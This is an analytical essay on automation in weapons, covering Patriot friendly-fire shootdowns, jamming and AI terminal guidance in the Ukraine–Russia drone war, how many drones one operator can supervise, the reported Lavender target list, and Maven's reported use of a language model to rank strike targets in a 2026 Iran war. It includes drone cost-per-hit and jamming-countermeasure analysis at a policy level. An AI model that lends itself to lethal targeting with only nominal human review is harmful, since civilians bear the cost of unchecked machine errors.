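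### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system classified the first, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and according to Hawley, the crew did what the Army had trained it to do.

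Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any further shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18.

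In a third incident, an American fighter bombed a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the aircraft beforehand.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on a briefing from the Army's early review, which recommended operating Patriot manually and said earlier exercises had already shown that it identified aircraft unreliably. After a longer inquiry, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly. Batteries received too little information from other radars, the operating method was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

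The board thought that such a method would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shots at aircraft amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. An operator who had learned from experience that the system rarely misjudged an aircraft could easily have trusted it too much when it was about to fire.

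Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned that people are bad at supervising a machine that seldom requires intervention. An Army general later described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. After 2003, the Army taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but by 2017 it had not lengthened their training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests.

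Tighter control also had a drawback. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so it is unknown how many would have got through under the rule. The Defense Science Board had judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage.

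Human approval can also fail to prevent mistakes when the machine is right. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but officers under stress took it for a fighter descending to attack. Better automation for combining the data might have prevented the disaster, as some research suggests, but the officers misread data that was already enough to cast doubt on the attack.

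### Missile speed against reaction time

Faster attacks repeatedly led to more automatic defences. According to Work, Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 prompted the US military to automate parts of its air defence. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water, and the United States later developed Phalanx. In 2019, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the head of the American Missile Defense Agency, said that current speeds and reaction times left no alternative to artificial intelligence. Small drones also put pressure on defenders despite being slow. They have got past some air defences, and armies now use interceptor drones against them.

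This contest between attack and defence fits the usual definition of an arms race poorly. Phalanx entered service 13 years after the Eilat sank, and its makers had produced about 850 by 2017, or roughly 22 a year since production began. Neither the delay nor the production rate suggests an unusually fast build-up. SIPRI found automatic or semi-automatic air defences in at least 89 countries in 2017, and 63 of them had more than one type. Much of this is proliferation, because many buyers have no rivalry with one another and far fewer countries make the systems. Patriot alone has 18 operators, according to *Patriot*, a page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ownership is also a poor measure of how often crews use the automatic mode.

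The fear that a rival will automate first explains even less. A navy facing fast missiles has a reason to automate its guns even if its enemy requires an officer to approve every launch. In the payoff game, both states are better off if neither automates. But two navies that gave up automatic fire would still face each other's missiles, so both might be worse off unless they also limited the missiles.

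### Why these systems caused little alarm

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted systems such as Phalanx in 2020 because it judged that they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Military writers also accept them. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, calls rapid missile defence a generally accepted necessity and treats it as teamwork between people and machines, separate from the use of autonomous weapons.

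Like a border turret, a ship's defensive gun does little to threaten a rival's territory, although it can make an attacking fleet harder to stop. Larger defences have caused alarm. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles, and the Americans soon gave up their own system, Safeguard. The usual explanation is that a state able to block retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and that worry would apply whether or not a person approved each interception. More recently, Western governments have worried about Russian and Chinese air defences because these systems can keep Western aircraft at a distance.

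The campaign's reasons hold better for Phalanx far out at sea than for Patriot in 2003. Patriot was aiming at what it had classified as missiles, but it hit crewed aircraft, and the sky over Iraq was not a controlled setting. *Meaning-less Human Control* makes the broader objection that diplomats concentrated on future weapons, which let militaries establish through everyday use, with little public debate, that a person with a few seconds to object counts as being in control.

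So far, this standard has not automatically carried over to weapons aimed at people. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to detect, warn and shoot intruders by itself. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, and DODAAM told sources used by SIPRI researchers that every customer had set the turret to require a password and a manual command before firing. Buyers had time for these steps because the turret can detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight, and someone walking from there would take about half an hour to reach it.

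## The drone war between Russia and Ukraine

The pilot of an attack drone in Ukraine may lose contact with it seconds before it hits. Since 2022 both armies have tried to solve this problem, sometimes by having software carry out part of the attack and sometimes by keeping the pilot in control to the end. This makes the war a good test of whether competition forces armies to automate. Nearly every figure comes from one of the two armies or from a company that sells to one, so the evidence requires caution.

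### Jamming, new frequencies and cable

The most common attack drone in this war is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video and usually crashes into its target. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, estimated in its *Key Takeaways* that Russia made about two million FPVs in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million.

Jamming is the obvious defence against an FPV drone flown by radio. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found that Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable vehicles and positions, and larger ones to disrupt signals over wide areas. Ukraine also jams signals, and often disrupts its own drones by doing so.

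Changing frequencies was an early response to jamming. In 2022, drones from the American company Skydio did badly in Ukraine because they used fixed frequencies. Skydio had designed them to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine by 2024 and helped develop a more jam-resistant model. But an enemy can learn to jam the new frequencies too. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025, still found standard FPVs "highly susceptible" to jamming. In September 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that Ukrainian companies were showing modular FPVs with changeable frequencies.

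Another answer to jamming was the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. As early as the winter and spring of 2025, Russian crews were systematically attacking roads behind the Ukrainian front with loitering munitions and FPVs, including fibre-optic ones. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* compared the effect to that of an air force bombing supply routes.

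Both armies now fly some of their drones on cables. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) put the share in April 2026 at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, but it gave no method, so the figures are at best a rough guide.

### Finishing the attack without a link

Terminal guidance is another way to counter jamming. Once the pilot has locked on to a target, software tracks it in the camera image, so jamming that begins after the lock has little effect.

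The last stretch of the flight matters most because jammers are often near what they protect. Suppose that a pilot hits with half of the drones whose link holds, and that jamming breaks the link in 70% of attacks. Only 15% of all the drones then hit. Better training can't help much, since even a perfect pilot would hit with only 30%.

Terminal guidance would be useful even against an enemy with no jammers. Hills and buildings can block the radio signal when a drone flies low. Bondar also reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres in that time, so a pilot aiming at the truck on the screen is steering toward where it used to be.

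Terminal guidance can leave the pilot unable to call off an attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre. If the link is gone and a civilian bus pulls up beside the target truck during that time, nobody can stop the attack, whereas the pilot of a fibre-optic drone still could.

Ukraine adopted the technology quickly, though from a very low base. It began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it made that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half, or about a million, of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Kyiv had published no such target. According to Axe, large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 for FPVs and in 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front.

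### Hit rates and who reports them

Bondar's interviewees said terminal guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but some of the companies sell guidance modules, and the soldiers wanted more of these modules. The study also describes the improvement as three to four times, although an increase from 15% to 75%, the midpoints of the two ranges, is fivefold.

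The success rate without guidance software depends heavily on the pilot. Frontline operators told Bondar that small FPV missions usually succeed only 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled operators succeed 30–50% of the time. Comparing software-guided drones with drones flown by average pilots therefore overstates how much the software would help an expert.

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, tested AI guidance modules from seven companies on a range. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a company passed if its drone hit the vehicle at least twice in three tries, and six of the seven passed.

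A module that hits 75% of the time would pass this test 84% of the time, so six passes out of seven is about what one would expect from the interviews. But a module that hits 60% of the time would still pass 65% of the time, and seven companies are too few to distinguish between the two hit rates. The test also took place on a range, where the target vehicle did not return fire as it might in combat.

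Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The ministry had an interest in this result because it was recommending these products for purchase, and a tenfold increase is easier to reach from a small starting number.

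The ministry also reported more than 257,000 verified strikes by Ukrainian drones in October 2026, roughly 2.5 times as many as in January, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). If guided strikes grew tenfold while all strikes grew 2.5 times, the guided share roughly quadrupled. The starting share is unknown, so guided strikes could still be rare (up from 1% to 4%) or could now be the majority (up from 20% to 80%).

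### What a hit costs

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told Bondar that its guidance module costs around $50 to $100. Prices for the rest of the drone vary, so the calculations here use an illustrative $500 for it and $75 for the module. The cost per hit is the price of one complete drone divided by the share of drones that hit their targets.

| | Share that hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
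|---|---|---|---|
| **Average pilot, no guidance** | 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| **Best pilots, no guidance** | 50% | 2 | $1,000 |
| **With terminal guidance** | 75% | 1.3 | $767 |

For an average pilot, guidance cuts the cost of a hit by 77%. This roughly matches Bondar's finding that units often need one or two guided drones for a target that used to take eight or nine.

At these prices, the module pays for itself if it raises the average pilot's hit rate from 15% to just over 17%, so an army would save money by buying it even if the manufacturers had exaggerated most of the improvement. Guidance also saves money on drones that cost much less than $500. Even with the least favourable figures from the interviews (a 20% hit rate without guidance, 70% with it, and a $100 module), it saves money on any drone that costs more than $40.

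Terminal guidance is mainly a cheap substitute for skill that most pilots don't have, so the case for it is much weaker for the best pilots. If they hit half the time without guidance and 70% of the time with it, a $100 module lowers the cost per hit only on a drone that costs more than $250.

A hit also does not always destroy the tank. The software usually gets the drone to the tank, but it may miss the weak spot that an expert would aim for. If an army needs two software-guided hits to destroy a tank, it pays $1,533 at the prices in the table, which is more than it pays for one well-placed hit by an expert pilot.

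According to figures from Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, his units flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November 2026 and hit 188,145 targets, or 43 for every 100 missions. That is far above the 10–15% in Bondar's interviews. But Brovdi's units fly many types of guided and unguided drones, so the difference may be due more to good pilots or to how the units count than to AI.

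Brovdi also put the cost of killing or wounding one Russian soldier at $1,050. For the 50,289 casualties he claims, that comes to about $53 million, or $281 per target and $121 per strike mission. A mission would then cost barely more than one of The Fourth Law's more expensive modules. The figure may be this low because his units reuse many of their drones, or because it leaves out much of their spending. Either way, it is not a reliable measure of what a hit costs, and a commander competing for funds has reason to choose a counting method that gives a lower cost.

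### Who picks the target

In documented practice, a person picks the target and software completes the approach. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, described it this way to Janes, a defence publisher, and Bondar's interviewees gave the same account. The defence ministry insisted in September 2026 that a human still decides whether to strike. The ministry would probably have wanted to reassure Ukraine's allies whether or not this was true, but its statement matches what the companies told Bondar about the products they were selling.

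The evidence for claims that drones choose targets on their own is weaker. The best-known claim concerns the Hornet, a drone that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles. In May 2026, experts told the BBC that Hornets can identify and track targets by themselves after crews launch them towards an area (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Nick Brown of Janes said that Ukraine could send hundreds of them towards a general area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them".

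Brown's description could fit either a drone that finds a truck and shows it to an operator, who approves the attack, or an autonomous weapon that finds the truck and attacks it without approval. Identifying and tracking a target are only the first steps of an attack, and the experts' account does not establish whether an operator must approve the last one. Axe's article is also ambiguous, calling these drones "autonomous" in one place and "A.I.-assisted" in another.

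Reports of "autonomous strikes" in Ukraine may describe drones flown by a remote pilot. Ukrainian law had no definition of an autonomous weapon when Bondar wrote her study, and her sources often used "autonomous" for any drone.

Still, the technology for the more worrying, fully autonomous weapons is close. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert said that an operator can guide a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies a target by itself, even without contact with the operator. He thought fully autonomous weapons were still premature, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Several companies that Bondar visited said full autonomy was their goal.

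Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said in December 2026 that Russia was also using AI-equipped drones to attack Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He said automatic target recognition still made many errors. Those errors are part of the accident cost *c* in the payoff game, and they give an army a reason to have a person choose targets whatever its enemy does.

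Keeping a person involved does not protect civilians if that person means to kill them. Russian FPV pilots, who can see exactly what their drones are about to hit, have struck people who were clearly civilians so often that the practice has become known as a "human safari". ISW cites a United Nations inquiry that found war crimes and crimes against humanity. When a person authorises a strike, though, there is at least someone to hold responsible for it.

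### Interceptor drones and jet drones

Away from the front line, Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed-type drones, which usually fly to coordinates that a person set before launch. Ukraine tested interceptor drones against them in combat in 2025 and began using interceptors on a large scale in 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March, and that by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to Ukrainian sources. It also reports that Russia launched fewer drones in the months after that.

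Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, which are harder to intercept. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. From the start of autumn to mid-November, it launched another 9,458, along with 10,946 ordinary drones and decoys, according to LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026). Ukraine shot down about 80% of the ordinary ones and 60–70% of the jet-powered ones. Jet-powered drones therefore made up 46% of the autumn launches but 56–63% of those Ukraine failed to shoot down.

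These rates cover every kind of defence, and Ukraine's General Staff gives fighter aircraft a key role against jet drones. In October it reported a rate of nearly 60% over three months for one jet model, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. Ukraine was still testing new interceptors then, although some had already shot down dozens of jet drones.

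Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an interceptor that automates 95% of an interception, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*. The remaining 5% includes the decision to attack, since the operator chooses a target from a display of moving threats and orders the strike. The interceptor then flies to the target and recognises it by itself. Targets with no one on board are also about the easiest case for automation, as they were for Phalanx.

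This exchange meets both conditions for an arms race, because each side built up quickly and in response to the other. Russia may continue it. President Zelensky said in September that internal Russian documents showed large planned spending on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) puts the figure at $12 billion. Zelensky was asking allies for air defences, so he had a reason to publicise a high figure. Russia competed on speed and numbers, though. It answered the interceptors with a faster engine, which required no change in who chose the target.

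### How quickly each side copied the other

According to Bondar, either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks. Software takes longer to copy because Ukrainian companies encrypt it, and her interviewees believed that this kept Ukraine ahead. They may have been inclined to believe this, and companies that sell encrypted software have a commercial interest in saying it.

Larger changes took months. Russia was launching jet drones in large numbers within about three months of Ukraine's surge in interceptor flights. Four months later, Ukraine still had no mass-produced counter to them. Harasym and colleagues blame political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. New ways of fighting spread even more slowly. Russia was systematically attacking supply roads with drones by the winter and spring of 2025, if not earlier, and Ukraine began its large campaign against Russian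 convoys with AI-guided fixed-wing drones about a year later.

The jets and the attacks on supply roads suggest that ideas moved in both directions, although StrategyPage describes Ukraine as the innovator and Russia as the imitator. Some similarities also have other causes, since both armies faced jamming and both could buy fibre-optic cable. *Speed and Risk* (2026), a journal article on wartime adaptation, cites a Ukrainian technician who said the two sides had already modified the same kind of cable drone in different ways.

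The weapons are also reaching countries outside the war. On 1 July 2026, Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones to the US Army, and the Pentagon has since ordered 1,320 more FPVs from a Ukrainian company, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. They note that cartel drone attacks were already growing before then, and that so far human skill has spread, rather than AI.

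### Did rivalry force autonomy?

Each side's defences plainly pushed the other to change its drones. Whether they pushed it to remove the operator is a separate matter.

| Problem | Answer | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| **Jamming on known frequencies** | New frequencies | Flies the drone until it hits |
| **Jamming across many frequencies** | Fibre-optic cable | Flies the drone until it hits |
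| **Jamming, signal delay, unskilled pilots** | Terminal guidance | Picks the target, but may be unable to call off the attack |
| **Mass attacks by long-range drones** | Interceptor drones | Picks the target and orders the strike |
| **Interceptor drones** | Jet-powered drones | Sets the destination before launch |

Fibre-optic cable is the clearest evidence against the idea that competition forces armies to adopt autonomy. Armies used both cable and terminal guidance to overcome jamming, under the same competitive pressure, but cable left the pilot in full control. An army could therefore keep its pilots in control without accepting defeat. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* likewise treats cable and AI as two ways of dealing with jamming.

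But a cable limits a drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break. No practical cable could reach the convoys that Ukraine attacks up to 150 miles behind the front. A drone on a cable also needs a trained pilot for the whole flight, and Ukraine is short of people. Bondar found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to replace soldiers with machines because Russia has many more soldiers. New operators can learn to use autonomously guided drones in 30 minutes to a day, while manual flying takes long practice. At Bondar's hit rates, these drones also get about five times as many hits as manually flown ones in the same number of flights.

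Some long-range drones still relied on human pilots. The Lyutyi, which reportedly made up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly part of its route by itself when Bondar studied it. Ukrainian long-range drones needed automatic navigation to cross the heavily jammed border. But an operator still flew most of the Lyutyi's final approach, even to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. One would expect this pattern if jamming determined when software was used, with software taking over where the signal was worst and a person staying in control where a link was available.

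Competition therefore explains much of the demand for terminal guidance, although signal delay and the pilot shortage would have created some of it anyway. The fear that a rival will automate first explains very little, as with ship defences, because Ukraine would have faced Russian jammers and a larger Russian army even if human pilots had controlled every Russian drone. Russia's motive seems similar, since Lee expects it to put AI into more of its drones and missiles in 2027 to get past Ukrainian air defences.

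The pressure may grow with the number of drones. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, told UA.News that Ukraine plans to make 8–9 million FPVs in 2026, about three times ISW's estimate for 2025. That figure is a plan, not a count of drones delivered, and it comes from someone who thinks the drones are working. If Ukraine comes close to that number, it will need far more pilots or will have to let each one supervise more drones.

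Ukraine's diplomacy suggests that, despite the war, it is still willing to accept some limits on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, LB.ua, citing The Guardian, listed Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol on autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks, where Russia obstructed stricter limits. A country in an assurance game would behave this way, since it would accept limits that also bound its enemy. But Ukraine may also have had little to give up, because a rule that a person must choose each target would leave most of its documented drones legal, including those that finish the attack by themselves.

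## Swarms and target lists, where approvals outnumber people

A pilot flying one drone can approve every attack with almost no extra effort, because she is already watching the target. Approval becomes a separate task when one person is responsible for many machines, as in a swarm, where drones coordinate with one another and a person supervises them as a group. Software that proposes bombing targets causes the same problem even without drones, because the list of targets can grow much faster than the number of staff who check it.

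### How many machines one person can run

Researchers who study teams of people and robots use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one operator can handle. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit it to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

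machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each machine runs unattended for 5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 11 machines. After attending to the first, the operator spends 5 minutes on the other ten and returns just as the first needs attention again.

Experiments have given similar numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, a 2014 paper, describes an early study with simulated robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Taranta and colleagues cite work that puts the limit between eight and twelve. In pilot runs for *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover took about 38 seconds. If every interruption took that long, one person could handle about seven drones.

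The formula gives an upper limit, because an operator with 11 machines has no spare time. If all 11 need help at once, the last one waits five minutes. That delay matters little for a robot mapping a building, but a drone that needs approval to hit a moving truck may lose the truck.

Fan-out also rises when operators rush. In the example, cutting the interaction time from 30 seconds to 5 raises fan-out from 11 machines to 61. The formula gives the same result whether the operator is faster because of a better display or because they have stopped looking properly.

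### A thousand drones in ten minutes

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each drone reaches a target within ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each attack. The approvals take 30,000 seconds of work, and each person has 600 seconds, so the army needs at least 50 people. This assumes that targets appear at a steady rate and nobody asks for a second look. If all the drones find their targets in the last two minutes, the army needs 250 people.

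An army that requires human authorisation still needs only 50 people, 95% fewer than the thousand pilots who would have to fly these drones by hand. The approvals take 8 hours and 20 minutes of work in total, about one working day for one person, so wages are a poor reason to drop the requirement. It is harder to have 50 trained people ready at the same moment and to keep a radio link to every drone that can carry a picture of the target.

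The army could spread the attack over an hour and manage with nine people, but the defenders could then shoot at the drones in smaller batches. The army probably sent a thousand drones to overwhelm the defenders. It could instead approve several attacks at once.

| What a person approves | Approvals | People needed | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each target** | 1,000 | 50 | Staff, and some speed |
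| **Groups of 20 targets** | 50 | 3 | Most of the time for each target, which falls to 1.5 seconds |
| **Any military vehicle in an area** | 1 | 1 | Any human look at the targets before the attack |

Approving targets as a group works well for 20 tanks crossing an open field but badly for a convoy with an ambulance in the middle. If the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each vehicle in the convoy, approving them together saves no time. The drones still count as semi-autonomous under the American definition because the supervisor chose a particular group.

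When the supervisor approves an area rather than individual targets, the drones are autonomous weapons, because software then determines which objects are military vehicles. This is true even if she studies the map for an hour before she agrees. She is like a ship's captain who switches on Phalanx, except that a town changes faster than an empty sea and has far more civilians in it.

An army could also let software handle the obvious targets and send people only the doubtful ones. If a fifth of the targets were doubtful, ten people would be enough. But nobody would then catch the software's mistakes on the targets it had classed as obvious.

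### The OFFSET field exercises

The best field evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Over six field exercises at US Army urban training sites, two industry teams built up swarms of small ground robots and drones. Taranta and colleagues, from the Northrop Grumman team, had one user control 174 vehicles at the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

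The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured how hard the person was working. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded firmly that one person can. Their swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset and chose "plays", such as surveying a building. Adams compared this to a quarterback calling plays in American football (*How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Oregon State University). Software picked the vehicles, planned their routes and replaced drones that had low batteries. Sending twenty drones on a play took little more attention than sending one, so the commander could supervise far more than the usual limit of eight to twelve.

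Sensors tracked the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload estimate every five seconds. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, were above the overload threshold. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the team struggled with a failing network.

The low average partly reflects long quiet periods. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes. A battle would presumably resemble those minutes more than the rest of the exercise. The team could not measure the strain on the commander's eyes, so it used a model of one person supervising one aircraft instead. It tested only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system.

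The commander deployed 103 different vehicles during the visitors' day shift, but the team had only 91 physical ones ready, so at least 12 were simulated. The commander also had help from people who monitored safety, changed batteries and looked after the network. Taranta and colleagues list five separate roles in their own team.

The commanders ran into many problems. During one shift the network kept failing for an hour and a half, and when the drones took off in strong wind, some of the older ones crashed. Another time the position data was at least half a minute out of date, and a commander recalled, "we were flying blind". Commanders sometimes could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one at a time, which one commander called "not only tedious, but error prone". Approving targets one at a time would bring back much the same work.

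OFFSET did not test that work. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot that read a tag looked up what it represented and responded. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects could produce more errors and add to the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it helped little outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. The exercises therefore support the claim that one person can direct about a hundred vehicles, but not that the same person can check what they are about to attack.

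Engineers often treat these two jobs as one. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, cites OFFSET and proposes moving people from piloting to setting goals, handling exceptions and authorising actions. Better software can reduce the number of exceptions, but if a person must authorise every attack, the number of authorisations still grows with the number of targets.

### Swarm trials in 2026

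Companies now advertise control by a single operator. Swarm Aero (2026) announced in June that one operator had used its software to command aircraft and boats at a US Navy experiment in Florida, from finding a target to checking the damage. Its chief executive spoke of "dozens" of machines, but its list of results mentions seven platforms. The company also reported hits with all three live shots, but a weapon that hits half the time would do the same in one out of eight such tests on average.

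The US Army and its allies practised massing drones in Lithuania during Project Flytrap, an exercise with nearly 1,000 personnel. They sometimes used tens of drones at a time, far fewer than the thousand in the example above, according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026). Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported that the French company Thales has begun flight trials of a swarm under one operator.

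Short demonstrations probably make these systems look better than they are. *From One to Many* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found a task harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions. A more useful trial would report how long operators looked at each target and how many wrong targets they rejected.

### Lavender

Target lists put the same strain on approval, even though a person still orders every strike. The best-known case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the magazine +972 based on accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, which Fortune (2024) could not verify.

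According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point its list had as many as 37,000 names. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he would spend about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the person was male.

The officers also said that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. This presumably means that about a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, were not militants. (If Lavender had wrongly marked a tenth of all civilians in Gaza, which had about two million people, the list would have been several times longer.) Checking that a target is male would catch women the software had marked by mistake, but not male civilians.

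The army disputed this account, saying that the software's output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover noted in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army's statement did not deny that Lavender existed. The army and the officers could both be telling the truth about who approved the strikes, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name does make the decision. They disagree about whether that decision was a real check.

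The officers blamed the short reviews on the length of the list and the low importance of most people on it, but length alone is a weak excuse. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take 206 hours. Fifty officers working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in just over two weeks, or an hour on each and finished in about three months. If the officers' account is right, the army chose not to spend that time on people it considered unimportant. Fear of a rival automating first does not explain the choice, because Hamas apparently had no comparable system.

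### The first day of the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven, Palantir's targeting software, with helping to strike them, and says this was ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

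Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the system, reported that it worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to help find and rank targets. Retellings of the report differ on the scale. OODA Loop says the software found and ranked 1,000 targets in the first day, while the passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* mentions "hundreds" of suggestions. Neither version gives the number of these targets that were on American lists before the war.

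That gap matters because planners can prepare and review targets long before the first aircraft takes off, so a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't mean that someone had only 86 seconds to approve each one. According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person did the equivalent for Iran in two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a drop from at least 50 hours of work per target to about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his own product, so the comparison may overstate the improvement, but even by his account the preparation took much longer than the day of strikes.

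Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that people would always make the final decisions and that AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Some experts fear that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp, Tech Brew reported. The strike totals cannot show whether they are right, because they do not include the number of reviewers or the time each one spent.

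A slow review would have been feasible. Thirty minutes on each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The time available also depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may drive away while an officer reads the file, but factories stay in place, and the White House's count includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base.

Critics have blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran, and news media have reported damage to civilian facilities. The damage alone does not show whether the cause was software, old intelligence, a stray bomb or a person's decision, so linking any particular strike to AI would require investigating how that target got onto the list. Several militaries already used AI in targeting, and RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the scale and pace of the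 campaign were new.

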